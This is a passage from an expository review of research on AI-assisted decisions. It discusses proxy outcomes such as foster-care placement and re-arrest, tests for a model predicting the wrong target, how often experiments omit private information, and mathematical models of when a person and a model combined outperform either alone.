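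Hiring sales staff involves both problems. Recorded sales may be a poor measure of how well someone sells, perhaps because some employees get better territories. Even a perfect measure of selling would leave out whether the person is rude to customers or makes colleagues miserable. Wang and colleagues point out that a firm that hires purely on predicted sales may therefore lose sales overall.

### Imagining a perfect prediction

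A thought experiment called the Oracle Test helps reveal these problems. You imagine that the model predicts its proxy perfectly, then ask what would still worry you. Guerdan and colleagues credit the test to a 2018 paper on child-abuse hotlines by Alexandra Chouldechova and others.

At the Allegheny hotline, a model that predicted its target perfectly would identify exactly which children were going to enter foster care within two years. Knowing about a visiting relative or a father in jail could not improve the prediction, because it would already be right. Imagining this model therefore sets aside anything the screener knows that would help predict placement, and leaves the problems with using placement as the target.

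Even a model that perfectly predicted which children would be placed outside the home would miss abuse that never leads to a placement, and it would predict any removals that officials make out of prejudice. Knowing that a child will be placed also doesn't show that an investigation would help the child. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from education, in which a model correctly predicts that a student will drop out. The student is leaving because of a planned move to another city, so extra tutoring would not help. In the courts, a judge with a perfect prediction of re-arrest would still have to decide how much a defendant's liberty should count.

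Coston and colleagues approach the oracle from the other side. They suggest that, before building anything, developers should write down what they would ask someone who could answer any question about the future, and then compare the answer with the outcomes in their data. For a hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency's records offer two candidates:

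- *Another call about the same child.* The agency has this outcome for every case, whether or not it investigated. But people can call when nothing is wrong, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour whatever the real danger.
- *Removal from the home.* This follows an official inquiry instead of a stranger's suspicion, but the agency observes it only for cases that it investigates.

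Neither is better in every respect. Switching from removals to repeat calls would avoid selective labels at the price of a different measurement error.

The Oracle Test requires no data, so a developer can use it before choosing a target. But it can uncover only the problems that somebody thinks of, and it does not show how large they are.

### Testing for the wrong target

A statistical test can sometimes show whether a model predicts something its developers did not intend. Coston (2026) proposes one in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Discriminant validity comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression. Coston defines it for a predictive model as predicting acceptable outcomes better than an "impermissible" one, such as race or a disease other than the one the model is meant to detect.

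The test requires the model's scores and a set of cases with records of all the acceptable outcomes and the impermissible one. It doesn't require measuring the construct itself. When there are several acceptable outcomes, the test works as follows.

1. Convert the scores separately into probabilities of each outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose. This shows how well the same score can predict each of them.
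2. For every remaining case, calculate how far each probability was from what happened, and rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
3. Average the rank of the impermissible outcome across all cases.
4. Shuffle the errors among the outcomes within each case many times, to find how often chance alone would rank the impermissible outcome so poorly.

The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones. A small p-value is evidence against this, so the model passes the test. If the p-value is large, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have this fault or the sample may be too small.

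Coston tried the test on a model that used law students' admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year marks would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year marks, overall marks and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the fourth outcome was gender, which was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass when the fourth outcome was race, which was the best predicted for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race did not pass either.

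The figure for race may be misleading because 93% of the people in the data were white. A model with no information about race could give everybody a 93% chance of being white and be nearly right for 93% of them. The equivalent guess for first-year marks is 50%, which is never nearly right. Converting the scores into probabilities does not remove that advantage. A measure called AUC gives better evidence because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. It is the chance that the model scores a random person who has an outcome above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year marks, so the model's score did separate white from non-white students better than stronger students from weaker ones.

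The result for COMPAS was less clear. Coston tested whether the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25, and could not establish that it does (p ≈ 1). The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for youth. When race was the impermissible outcome instead, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 after correcting for two tests.

Coston points out that a model can predict arrests much better than it predicts race even if arrests are a poor record of who commits crimes, so passing this test would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might well have passed, because it predicted costs accurately and the fault lay in what costs measure.

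### The case for proxies

Developers have good reasons to use proxies despite these problems. A recorded outcome lets anyone with access to the data check how often the model was right, and for whom. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias, trace it to the label and largely remove it because the algorithm had an explicit target. A doctor who enrols patients by judging who "needs" help is much harder to audit, since the doctor may never have said what that means. Wang and colleagues consider most such systems illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, but they accept that human judgement is often inconsistent and does not require anyone to state a goal clearly. Rules that officials write by hand have similar faults. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that the priority categories for American housing vouchers reflected a loose mixture of aims, such as favouring local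 residents and people thought to deserve help.

A proxy can also follow its construct closely enough to be useful. Coston and colleagues describe a study by Rhema Vaithianathan and others which found that the Allegheny placement score also identifies children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. The researchers concluded that foster-care placement is a reasonable proxy for harm. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on placements, because the agency's officials decide who enters foster care but not which children arrive at an emergency department. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of check more generally, by training a model on one proxy and testing how well it predicts others that experts consider relevant.

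Screeners worry about more than injuries, since a neglected child may never need hospital treatment. A good result on a second outcome can also conceal a serious bias. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, so the cost predictions would have passed a check against health. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score.

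## How many experiments leave both out, and why?

Call screeners, doctors and judges face both gaps at work, but experiments seldom include either. The best evidence is a count that Guerdan and colleagues published in 2023 along with their causal diagram. Of the 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions they examined, 66 (about 92%) left out private information, mismatched targets and any effect of the decision on the outcome.

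### The count of 72 experiments

Guerdan and colleagues started from a 2021 survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Lai and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences on computing and language technology for studies in which people made decisions with AI assistance, and followed up relevant references. They found more than 130 papers and, according to their methods section, kept just over 80. Guerdan and colleagues added 2022 studies from the same conferences and some recent preprints. They kept only experiments in which a model predicts something, and dropped those that focused on language tasks.

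They then worked out which parts of their diagram each experiment examined. In the 66 experiments, the researchers changed how the person and the model arrive at a decision, for example by adding an explanation of the prediction or by making participants wait for it. Like the apartment experiment, these experiments assume that the person and the model have the same information and that the recorded outcome is what the decision-maker wants. They also assume that the decision does not affect the outcome.

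The other six each looked at a different part of the diagram.

- *Unobservables (two experiments).* Hemmer and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), and Holstein and colleagues both asked people to predict house prices and gave them information that the model lacked. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants saw eight facts about each house and the model used five.
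- *Measurement error (one).* Gordon and colleagues, in *Jury Learning* (2022), studied the detection of toxic comments. Raters disagree about what is toxic, so the researchers had online moderators choose whose judgements a model should follow, and compared the result with a simple majority vote.
- *Selection bias (one).* Peng and colleagues, in *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), studied how the mix of candidates that people see affects bias in hiring.
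- *Omitted payoffs (two).* Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) and Fogliato and colleagues (2021) both used decisions about defendants. Green and Chen tested how people weigh a defendant's risk against other considerations, such as the value of the defendant's freedom.

No experiment varied how the decision affected the outcome, and none combined several of these problems, although a child-abuse hotline has nearly all of them at once.

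In one of the six, the toxicity study, moderators helped to design a model rather than decide cases with one. So no experiment in the count both varied how well the recorded outcome measures the construct and observed people deciding with the model's help. Guerdan and colleagues add that nobody had yet tried to separate justified doubt about a model with the wrong target from an unjustified dislike of algorithms. Managers need to know which of the two is the reason when staff override a score.

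### How reliable is the count?

Guerdan and colleagues do not list all 72 experiments or say who classified them, whether two people did so independently, or how often those people agreed. An appendix explains the reasoning for six of them and shows that some decisions were matters of judgement. In one of the six, a well-known 2015 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, participants played an admissions officer at a business school and predicted how well applicants would do. The measure of success averaged a student's grades, the respect of fellow students and the prestige of their later employer. Guerdan and colleagues put this among the standard experiments because Dietvorst and colleagues did not compare that measure with any other. Another reader might have given them some credit for trying to measure a construct with more than one proxy.

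Such disagreements would have to be very common to change the conclusion. If five of the 66 belonged with the exceptions, the share would fall from 92% to 85%. It would take 31 mistakes, all in the same direction, to bring it below half.

Guerdan and colleagues classified experiments by what the researchers examined, which is not always what the task contained. Counting jellybeans in a photograph involves almost no private knowledge and no gap between the record and the truth. The appendix also covers a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people judged loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The data in that experiment had selective labels and used arrests as a stand-in for crime. It still counts as one of the 66 because Green and Chen scored answers against the recorded outcomes and did not study the problems with those outcomes.

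The omission therefore takes two forms. Some experimenters choose a task in which the gaps barely exist, so their results may not carry over to a hotline. Others borrow a task that has these gaps from a court or a bank, but score participants as if it didn't. Their results can mislead even about the experiment itself, because a participant who thinks about crimes instead of arrests may score lower as a result.

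The exclusion of language tasks is hard to apply consistently. Experiments on toxic comments stayed in, as did one in which people guessed someone's occupation from a written biography. The survey by Lai and colleagues also includes experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews and answering law-school admission questions. In tasks like these, the person and the model normally read the same text and there is an answer key, so including more of them would probably have raised the 92% slightly.

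The count stops in 2022 and excludes generative models, so it is weak evidence about experiments with the chatbots that have since come into wide use. Other reviews of this literature cover different questions. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 studies published between January 2019 and August 2022, but classified them by task complexity. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure reliance. In at least one later experiment, a 2025 house-price study, Guo and colleagues departed from the pattern by disguising two features. The 92% is best read as describing research up to 2022, the period when most of the field's working ideas about over-reliance took shape.

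### Documented reasons for the omission

Researchers have written openly about several of the reasons, and most are practical.

Lai and colleagues point out that accuracy is a suitable measure only for tasks that have a right answer. The quality of a music recommendation, for example, depends on the listener, and people disagree about which comments are toxic. Most of the field has tried to improve the accuracy of people working with AI, so most experimenters have chosen tasks with an objective answer. In practice, that answer is a recorded outcome, and a construct such as a child's safety is rarely recorded.

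Participants' lack of expertise also matters. In their 2022 paper on reliance, Guerdan and colleagues explain that researchers simplify tasks so that online participants without expertise can attempt them. Lai and colleagues found that many of the tasks in their survey require expert knowledge, but experts seldom did them. A crowd worker playing the role of a judge has none of the private knowledge that a judge gains in court.

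The model also tends to start with a large advantage over laypeople. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model imitates human judgement, such as recognizing a horse in a picture, from tasks in which it finds patterns that people may not notice, such as predicting re-arrest. Most experiments use the second kind, because people have more to gain from help. But unaided people can be very poor at these tasks, and in experiments on fake reviews they did little better than guessing. When people this inaccurate disagree with the model and have no extra information, they will usually be wrong, so an experimenter will mostly see cases in which following the model was right.

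Public datasets strongly influence which tasks researchers study. Many experimenters chose re-arrest prediction because the COMPAS records were freely available. Lai and colleagues contrast this with hiring, where AI has caused much public concern but relatively few experiments exist because data are lacking. Several teams, using a popular census dataset, asked whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that Lai and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary and out of date. Salimzadeh and colleagues found little depth in the reasons researchers gave for choosing their tasks. One team picked a task because its field had plenty of datasets, and another because earlier studies had used it.

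Reusing a task makes results easier to compare, but it also means that later researchers leave out whatever the first ones left out.

Finally, experimenters want control. In eleven of the studies surveyed by Lai and colleagues, the researchers used no working model and made up the predictions themselves, which let them set the accuracy and decide what kinds of mistakes participants would meet. Two of the eleven asked people to recommend food or medicine for aliens. Nobody knows anything about alien medicine, so differences in background knowledge could not affect the results. This is an ingenious way to study how people read explanations, but it deliberately removes the private knowledge that makes a doctor worth consulting.

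### What follows from using a dataset

These reasons explain well why experiments use recorded outcomes. They do not fully explain why the person and the model so often have the same information, so we have to infer the rest from how experimenters build their studies.

A typical public dataset has one row for each case, with some features and an outcome. The experimenter uses the features both to train the model and to describe the case to participants, so the model and the participants get the same facts by default. Giving them different facts takes extra work. The dataset also lacks anything the original judge or loan officer noticed but did not record.

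The easiest way to give people and the model unequal information is to withhold some features from the model, as Holstein and colleagues did with three of their eight facts about houses. This works for anything that fits in a table, but it is much harder to give online participants the kind of knowledge that screeners use. An experimenter who wanted participants to hear how frightened a caller sounded would need actors or recordings of real calls, which are confidential. They would also need to know what later happened to each child to tell whether the fear in the caller's voice was a useful sign. Once a recording exists, a developer could in principle give it to a model, so in a laboratory a fact is unobservable to the model only because the experimenter withholds it.

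Experiments probably leave out intervention effects for a similar reason. Participants judge old cases whose outcomes are already recorded, so their decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, can't affect those outcomes. Experimenters could simulate an effect, for instance by telling participants that an investigation halves the risk to a child. But they would need an estimate of the effect's size, and in many fields nobody has a good one.

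Another reason is that most of these researchers were studying a different question. Many of the studies that Lai and colleagues surveyed test whether explaining a prediction helps people use it. A team with that question has little reason to complicate the task by adding information asymmetry or target-construct mismatch, so leaving both out is reasonable for any single study. It becomes a problem when nearly every study leaves them out and readers apply the combined results to hospitals and courts.

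### When can an experimenter call a decision bad?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, criticize many of the same experiments on different grounds. They argue that an experimenter can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants had enough information if a perfectly rational person who saw only what they saw could identify the best decision. If such a person could not, a poor score does not show that the participants reasoned badly.

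The rational participant needs to know the possible choices, the possible outcomes and how many points each combination earns. They also need enough information about past cases to work out how likely each outcome is. The best choice is the one with the highest expected score, as in the umbrella example.

Hullman and colleagues use the example of booking a flight that may be late, with these scores:

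| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If the chance of a delay is *q*, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5*q* and not booking has −0.5 + 1.3*q*, so booking is better when *q* is below about 36%. A participant who correctly puts the chance at 30% and books has decided well, even if the flight is late. But if the model had predicted an on-time flight, the same participant would count as over-relying under the usual definition, because they accepted advice that proved wrong.

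Hullman and colleagues then describe a version of the experiment that looks sound but fails their test. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for every wrong decision. They know the model is right 80% of the time and they see its confidence, but nobody clearly explains what the confidence figure means. Nobody tells them how often flights are late. The researchers find that participants who see explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

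The missing figure matters because it affects how often a prediction of delay is right. Leaving confidence aside, suppose the model correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of delay will be right 80% of the time, and participants should heed them. If only one flight in ten is late, those predictions will be right about 31% of the time, and participants should ignore them. Someone who doesn't know how often flights are late cannot know how far to trust the model. The researchers could fairly report that explanations changed behaviour, but not that the change was a mistake.

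Hullman and colleagues examined 46 of the studies surveyed by Lai and colleagues. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of them (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and only seven of those 10 did so in every version. Another 25 gave too little information, and the published descriptions of the other four were too vague to tell.

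Payment was also often inconsistent with how participants were judged. Only seven of the 39 experiments used the same rule for both, and at least 14 paid a flat fee. Participants on a flat fee have no stated reason to treat a false alarm differently from a missed case, so the experimenter cannot assume that they weighed the two errors as the analysis does.

Two of the researchers split the coding, discussed difficult cases, and published their coding guide and results. Their count is therefore easier to check than the one by Guerdan and colleagues, though they do not appear to have both coded every study. Both counts draw on the same survey, so they describe two weaknesses in one body of research and are not independent samples of the field.

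### Full information and simple tasks

The two criticisms seem to conflict. Guerdan and colleagues want experiments to resemble real decisions more closely, with private knowledge and imperfect targets. Hullman and colleagues want participants to know exactly what problem they are solving, which is easiest when the problem is small. An experimenter can explain three features, one base rate and a table of payoffs in a few minutes. Nobody could explain the hundreds of features in the Allegheny tool that quickly, or write down an agreed number of points for keeping a family together.

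Hullman and colleagues partly recognize this difficulty. They accept that experimenters cannot practically tell participants how every combination of many features relates to the outcome, and they allow them to show a sample of past cases instead. Even so, a researcher who wants to meet their standard with the least effort will probably choose a task with few features and an undisputed answer. The standard does not require this choice, which is inferred from researchers' incentives.

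The standard also doesn't require the person and the model to have the same information. It compares participants with a rational person who has the same information they do, even if the model's information is different. Suppose the model gives a flight a 20% chance of delay, and participants also receive a fog report that isn't available to the model. The experimenter tells them that, among past flights with this prediction, half of those with fog were late, compared with a tenth of those without. With the scores above, the best decision is to book when there is no fog and not to book when there is. The problem is fully specified even though the participant has private information, and relying on the model's 20% when there is fog is a clear mistake.

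What people already know is harder to deal with. A frequent flyer may have a good idea of which airports cause delays, but the experimenter has no record of it. Hullman and colleagues warn that a researcher who relies on such background knowledge is also testing whether participants' beliefs happen to match the dataset. They propose asking for a person's own prediction before showing the model's. The experimenter can then treat the two predictions as the available information and ask whether the person chose well between them. Hullman and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers as an example. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's performance with the payoff that a rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task.

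The standard also allows a mismatched target, as long as the experimenter knows the true outcome and pays participants according to it. For example, a model could predict arrests while participants earn money for correctly predicting crimes, provided they learn how arrests and crimes are related. But researchers seldom have a record of the construct for real cases, so they might have to invent the cases.

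Some experimenters deliberately leave the goal vague, hoping participants will apply the values they would use in real life. Hullman and colleagues doubt that this works, because participants don't face the real-life consequences of their choices. Someone paid to choose flights on a website, for example, will not miss a wedding if the flight is late. If participants choose differently, the experimenter also cannot tell whether they had different values or understood the instructions differently. Hullman and colleagues do not object to studying what people care about, but a study meant to discover people's goals cannot also count their decisions as errors because they pursued a different goal from the experimenter's.

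### A substitute task can reverse the answer

Few experiments compare a simplified task directly with the decision it stands in for. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison. A "proxy task" here is an easier activity that researchers use in place of a decision, and is unrelated to a proxy outcome such as foster-care placement. The proxy task in this study was guessing what an AI would answer. Researchers often use it to test explanations, on the theory that people who understand an AI can predict it.

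Participants in both online experiments saw the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The researchers made the AI wrong on six meals, at the same points in the sequence for everyone. Its explanations either showed four similar meals whose fat content was available to the AI or listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

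In the first experiment, participants learned the true fat content and had to guess the AI's answer. The researchers analysed the responses of 183 people, who trusted and preferred the explanations that used similar meals. In the second experiment, participants saw the same pictures and explanations but had to judge the fat content themselves, and they trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients. A designer who had run only the first experiment would have picked the explanation that people liked less when they had to make a decision.

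Participants in the second experiment preferred the lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to pay attention to the explanation when guessing the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision. They also watched people do the task in person while thinking aloud, and found that talking through a decision may itself make people try harder.

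This is good evidence that an apparently harmless simplification can change a result. It is only indirect evidence about private knowledge and mismatched targets, because Buçinca and colleagues varied neither. Their "actual" decision was itself simple, with a photograph that everyone could see, a recorded fat content and a simulated AI. A similar comparison would be a sensible way to test whether adding the two gaps changes results as much as replacing the task did.

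### The case for simple experiments

A simple experiment can isolate one mechanism. In the jellybean study, Park and colleagues (2019) tested whether people do better if they have to look at the picture for a while before the algorithm's estimate appears. If some participants had also received a tip about the size of the jar, their answers would have reflected both the delay and the tip, and the effect of the delay would have been harder to detect. Guerdan and colleagues expect the study's results to carry over best to real decisions where private knowledge and measurement error play little part, such as identifying forest cover from satellite images.

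More realistic tasks also have drawbacks. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that people working with an AI performed worse as the number of features on the screen increased. They also cite the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where extra features made it harder for people to notice the model's errors. An experimenter who gives participants private information also gives them more to read, so if they do worse, the cause might be the information itself or the amount of it.

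Random assignment somewhat weakens the argument for control. If an experimenter randomly chooses who sees an explanation, private knowledge will on average be equal in the two groups, and any reliable difference between them is an effect of the explanation. Hullman and colleagues likewise note that an experiment that is badly specified by their standard can still show that an AI changed people's decisions. Control matters more when the experimenter wants to claim that the change was an improvement, because that requires knowing what each participant should have done.

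Even a well-measured effect may depend on conditions the experimenter held fixed. Lai and colleagues warn that people may rely more on an AI when a task is hard for them, so a result from such a task may not apply where people outperform the model. A warning that makes people more hesitant to follow a model might not help in a laboratory where they know nothing the model doesn't, but might help a great deal at a hotline where screeners have extra information. It could also do harm at the hotline if screeners became confident enough to act on prejudice. An experiment in which nobody had private knowledge cannot show which outcome is more likely.

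The need to isolate a mechanism also doesn't explain why researchers nearly always isolate the same one. Green and Chen drew a diagram of how judges might weigh risk against other considerations, then tested one connection in it in an online experiment. Guerdan and colleagues recommend building up knowledge one connection at a time. The two house-price experiments with unobservables were no more elaborate than many of the 66. They used an ordinary task and a recorded price, and changed only who had which information.

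## When can extra knowledge make the pair better than either alone?

A stripped-down version of the house-price task shows how much private information can add. Let Y be the difference between a house's price and the local average, in tens of thousands of dollars, and suppose that

Y = x + z,

where x is the effect of the house's size and z is the effect of its condition. The two are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model knows x from the records, and the person knows z from a visit. This is an invented illustration, and real facts about houses rarely add up so neatly.

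The model has no information about z, which is 0 on average, so its best prediction is x. Its error is then z, which has a variance of 1. The person's best prediction is z, and their error also has a variance of 1. The table compares these two predictions with two ways of combining them.

| Prediction | Formula | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | x | 1 |
| Person alone | z | 1 |
| Average of the two | (x + z) / 2 | 0.5 |
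| Sum of the two | x + z | 0 |

Averaging the two predictions beats either party alone but wastes much of what they know. Suppose size and condition each add $10,000 to a house's value, and each party knows about only one of them. Both predict $10,000 above the local average, and so does their average, but the house is worth $20,000 more. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a general version of this in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. When forecasts differ and each is right on average for the cases in which it gives a particular figure, any weighted average of them is too close to the overall mean. For example, if several forecasters use different evidence and each puts the chance of an event at 90%, the combined evidence should give a chance above 90%, but the average is still 90%.

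If the person never visited the house and also knows only x, no rule for combining the two predictions can reduce the error variance below the model's 1, because the model already makes the best possible use of x. Adding the predictions would give 2x and double the error variance to 2. The right rule therefore depends on how much of their information the two parties share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats no overlap and complete overlap as the two extremes. Averages of ordinary forecasts usually improve when pushed further from the mean, but the averages of elite forecasting teams often need little or no push, because each member already uses nearly all the available information.

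### Information and skill

A person who knows only what the model knows can still help if the model uses that information imperfectly. Suppose both know the size of the house but not its condition, which adds 1 to the variance of their errors in predicting the price. Both also misjudge the effect of size, and these mistakes are independent with a variance of 0.5 each. Each party's error variance is then 1.5, and averaging their predictions reduces it to 1.25. Adding more people who don't know the condition can never reduce it below 1. The closer the model comes to making the best use of size, the less a person with the same information can correct.

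Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, name the two sources of complementarity. The first is information asymmetry, where either party may have information the other lacks. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, while a car's laser sensors may register something the driver cannot see. The second is capability asymmetry, where the parties process the same facts differently. A model can detect tiny variations in an image, while a person can learn a task from a few examples. The one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms belongs to the second kind, since people priced it better than the model did from the same facts.

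An experiment that gives the person and the model the same facts removes information asymmetry, so any complementarity has to come from skill. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that such experiments artificially limit what people can contribute. They also object to giving untrained online workers tasks that require expertise, since there is then no reason to expect a useful difference in skill either. If an experiment combines equal information with untrained workers, and the model is good, the theory predicts that the pair will rarely beat the model.

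A pair with a source of complementarity won't necessarily use it. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 imaginary cases. The model gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and in five cases both are wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would make only those five errors, eight fewer than the model. To avoid the last five, the two would have to work out an answer that neither had alone. For instance, a radiologist might suspect cancer where a model finds none, and correctly diagnose a benign tumour only by considering the patient's history together with the region the model highlighted.

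In the example, the pair makes nine errors. It corrects three of the eight cases where the person was right and the model wrong, and three of the five that both had wrong, but it gets two wrong that the model had right. Comparing only the totals would show four fewer errors than the model made alone and hide the two new mistakes.

### Dividing the cases or combining the judgements

A person and a model can divide the cases, each deciding some, or combine their judgements on the same case. Rastogi and colleagues call the gains from the first across-instance complementarity and the gains from the second within-instance complementarity. They used simulations to find out when each matters more.

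In their simulations, the outcome is the sum of ten random features plus noise. A simulated person and a simulated model both know some of the features, and the rest are split equally between them. Each learns from 8,000 past cases to predict the outcome from the features it knows. For each of 2,000 new cases, the researchers found the weighted average of the two predictions that came closest to the outcome. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a weight of 1 uses only one party's prediction.

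Across-instance complementarity is the variance of the person's weight across cases. Within-instance complementarity is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two parties' weights. If the person decides half the cases alone and the model decides the rest, the across-instance score is 0.25 and the within-instance score is 0. If the person has a weight of 0.3 and the model 0.7 in every case, the across-instance score is 0 and the within-instance score is 0.84.

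The best policy relied more on combining judgements within a case when the two parties had no features in common, and more on dividing the cases between them when they shared eight of the ten. This is because some mixture of the two predictions matches the true value exactly if that value lies between them, but if it lies beyond both, the best choice is the nearer prediction. The true value lies between the predictions in about 45% of cases when the parties share no features, but in only about 33% when they share eight, because more of each party's error then comes from noise that neither can predict.

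In another simulation, the person had nine features and the model had only the tenth, which was missing in some cases. The more often the model had its feature, the smaller the joint error and the greater the gain from combining judgements. The researchers also gave the two parties different goals, with the simulated person caring more about some errors than others. They judged the joint decision by a blend of the two goals, but the best policy left most cases entirely to one party rather than blending their decisions.

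These results are idealized because the researchers chose the weights knowing the outcomes, which no real decision-maker can do. But the simulations were also too strict in one way, because a weighted average cannot lie outside the two predictions. In the house example, this rules out the perfect solution whenever size and condition both raise the price or both lower it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

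In the house example, the person can tell that adding is right only if they know that the model's prediction leaves out the condition of the house. People often don't know what a prediction leaves out. The screener, for example, couldn't tell whether the risk score already included a mother's drug treatment. Treating two judgements as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence is a mistake called correlation neglect.

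Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use an example to show how much independence matters. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor and the model use different evidence, flags from both raise the chance to 83%, which may justify a treatment that neither flag could justify alone. If both flags come from the same blood test and always agree, the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83%.

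Amin and colleagues express the effect of assistance as a difference:

person's error alone − person's error with the model = value of the model's signal − misuse penalty

The value of the signal is how much the error would fall if the person combined both sources perfectly, which is similar to the information value that Guo and colleagues measured. The penalty is the average squared gap between that perfect prediction and the person's actual prediction. In the house example, the signal has a value of 1, because using it perfectly reduces the error from 1 to 0. Someone who averages instead of adding has a penalty of 0.5, so the model reduces their error by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the penalty exceeds the value, the person would do better without the model.

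The equation holds for squared error and some related scores, but not for a simple count of right and wrong answers. It also assumes that people make the best use of their own information when they work alone.

To study overlap, Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a large number of small, equally informative cues. The person has some of them and the model has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. Someone who allowed for the overlap perfectly could never be worse off with the model, and would do better than either party alone as long as each had cues that the other lacked. Someone with correlation neglect knows how good each source is but counts the shared cues twice. Their expected squared error is

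1/T + 2λm/T², where T = b + h + m.

Here *h* is the amount of information the person has about the case, *m* is the amount the model has, and *b* is the background information that comes from knowing what outcomes are typical. The person alone has an error of 1/(b + h), and the model alone has an error of 1/(b + m). Setting b and h to 1 gives the range of models with which this person could do better than either would alone.

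| Overlap | Model's information, where the person's is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | Any amount |
| 25% | Up to 2.56 |
| 50% | Up to 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | No model works |

At 60% overlap, a model with less than 0.40 makes the person worse because it adds too little new information to offset the double counting. A model with more than 1.21 does better without the person. As overlap increases, the lower limit rises and the upper limit falls until they meet. A developer who wants complementarity should therefore look for a model that supplies information its users lack, even if another model is more accurate on its own.

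Amin and colleagues also argue that a model's overlap with its users stays roughly constant as the model improves, provided it picks up new cues at random from the same pool. If people kept neglecting correlation, a good enough model would then eventually do better alone than with a user wherever there was some overlap. The assumption about new cues is doubtful in many workplaces. For example, if a county began feeding screeners' notes into its risk model, the new cues would be ones the screeners already had, and the overlap would rise. Amin and colleagues accept that the overlap can change when a model gains a new kind of input.

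They also assume that people give an AI model's evidence the weight it deserves. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), by the same team, drops that assumption and lets people discount the evidence. It shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, a more capable model can lower the accuracy of someone who neglects correlation. This can happen once the overlap exceeds 50% if the person trusts the model fully, but the overlap has to exceed roughly 86% if they give its evidence only about a quarter of the proper weight. Distrust can thus protect people from double counting, though it also leads them to make less use of good advice.

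Kong and colleagues estimated people's trust from data on 643 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet the workers gave the models' answers only about 29% of the weight they warranted. GPT-4o did better alone than with a worker. The researchers estimated that giving it the proper weight would have added about 2.6 points, while doing the same for the smaller model would have added almost nothing. The data are much less informative about correlation neglect, because the workers' knowledge and the models' overlapped too little to estimate well how far people allowed for that overlap.

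### When people don't know how good the model is

A person who knew how the two sets of errors were related could work out the best way to combine the predictions. Without that knowledge, they might use a fixed rule to turn two well-calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, such as "go with whoever is more confident". Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any such rule will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. They also find one approach that comes with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. An example would be overriding a risk score because the father it counts is in jail.

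Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what people would need to know about a model before they could use it safely. They imagine a scientist who asks a language model to forecast the results of experiments. The scientist can easily compare hundreds of the model's forecasts with their own, but would have to run the experiments to find out which are right. The scientist wants a rule that will reduce their error for any level of model accuracy they consider possible. Byun and Wilder call this complementarity, but it only requires the scientist to do better than they would alone, not better than the model.

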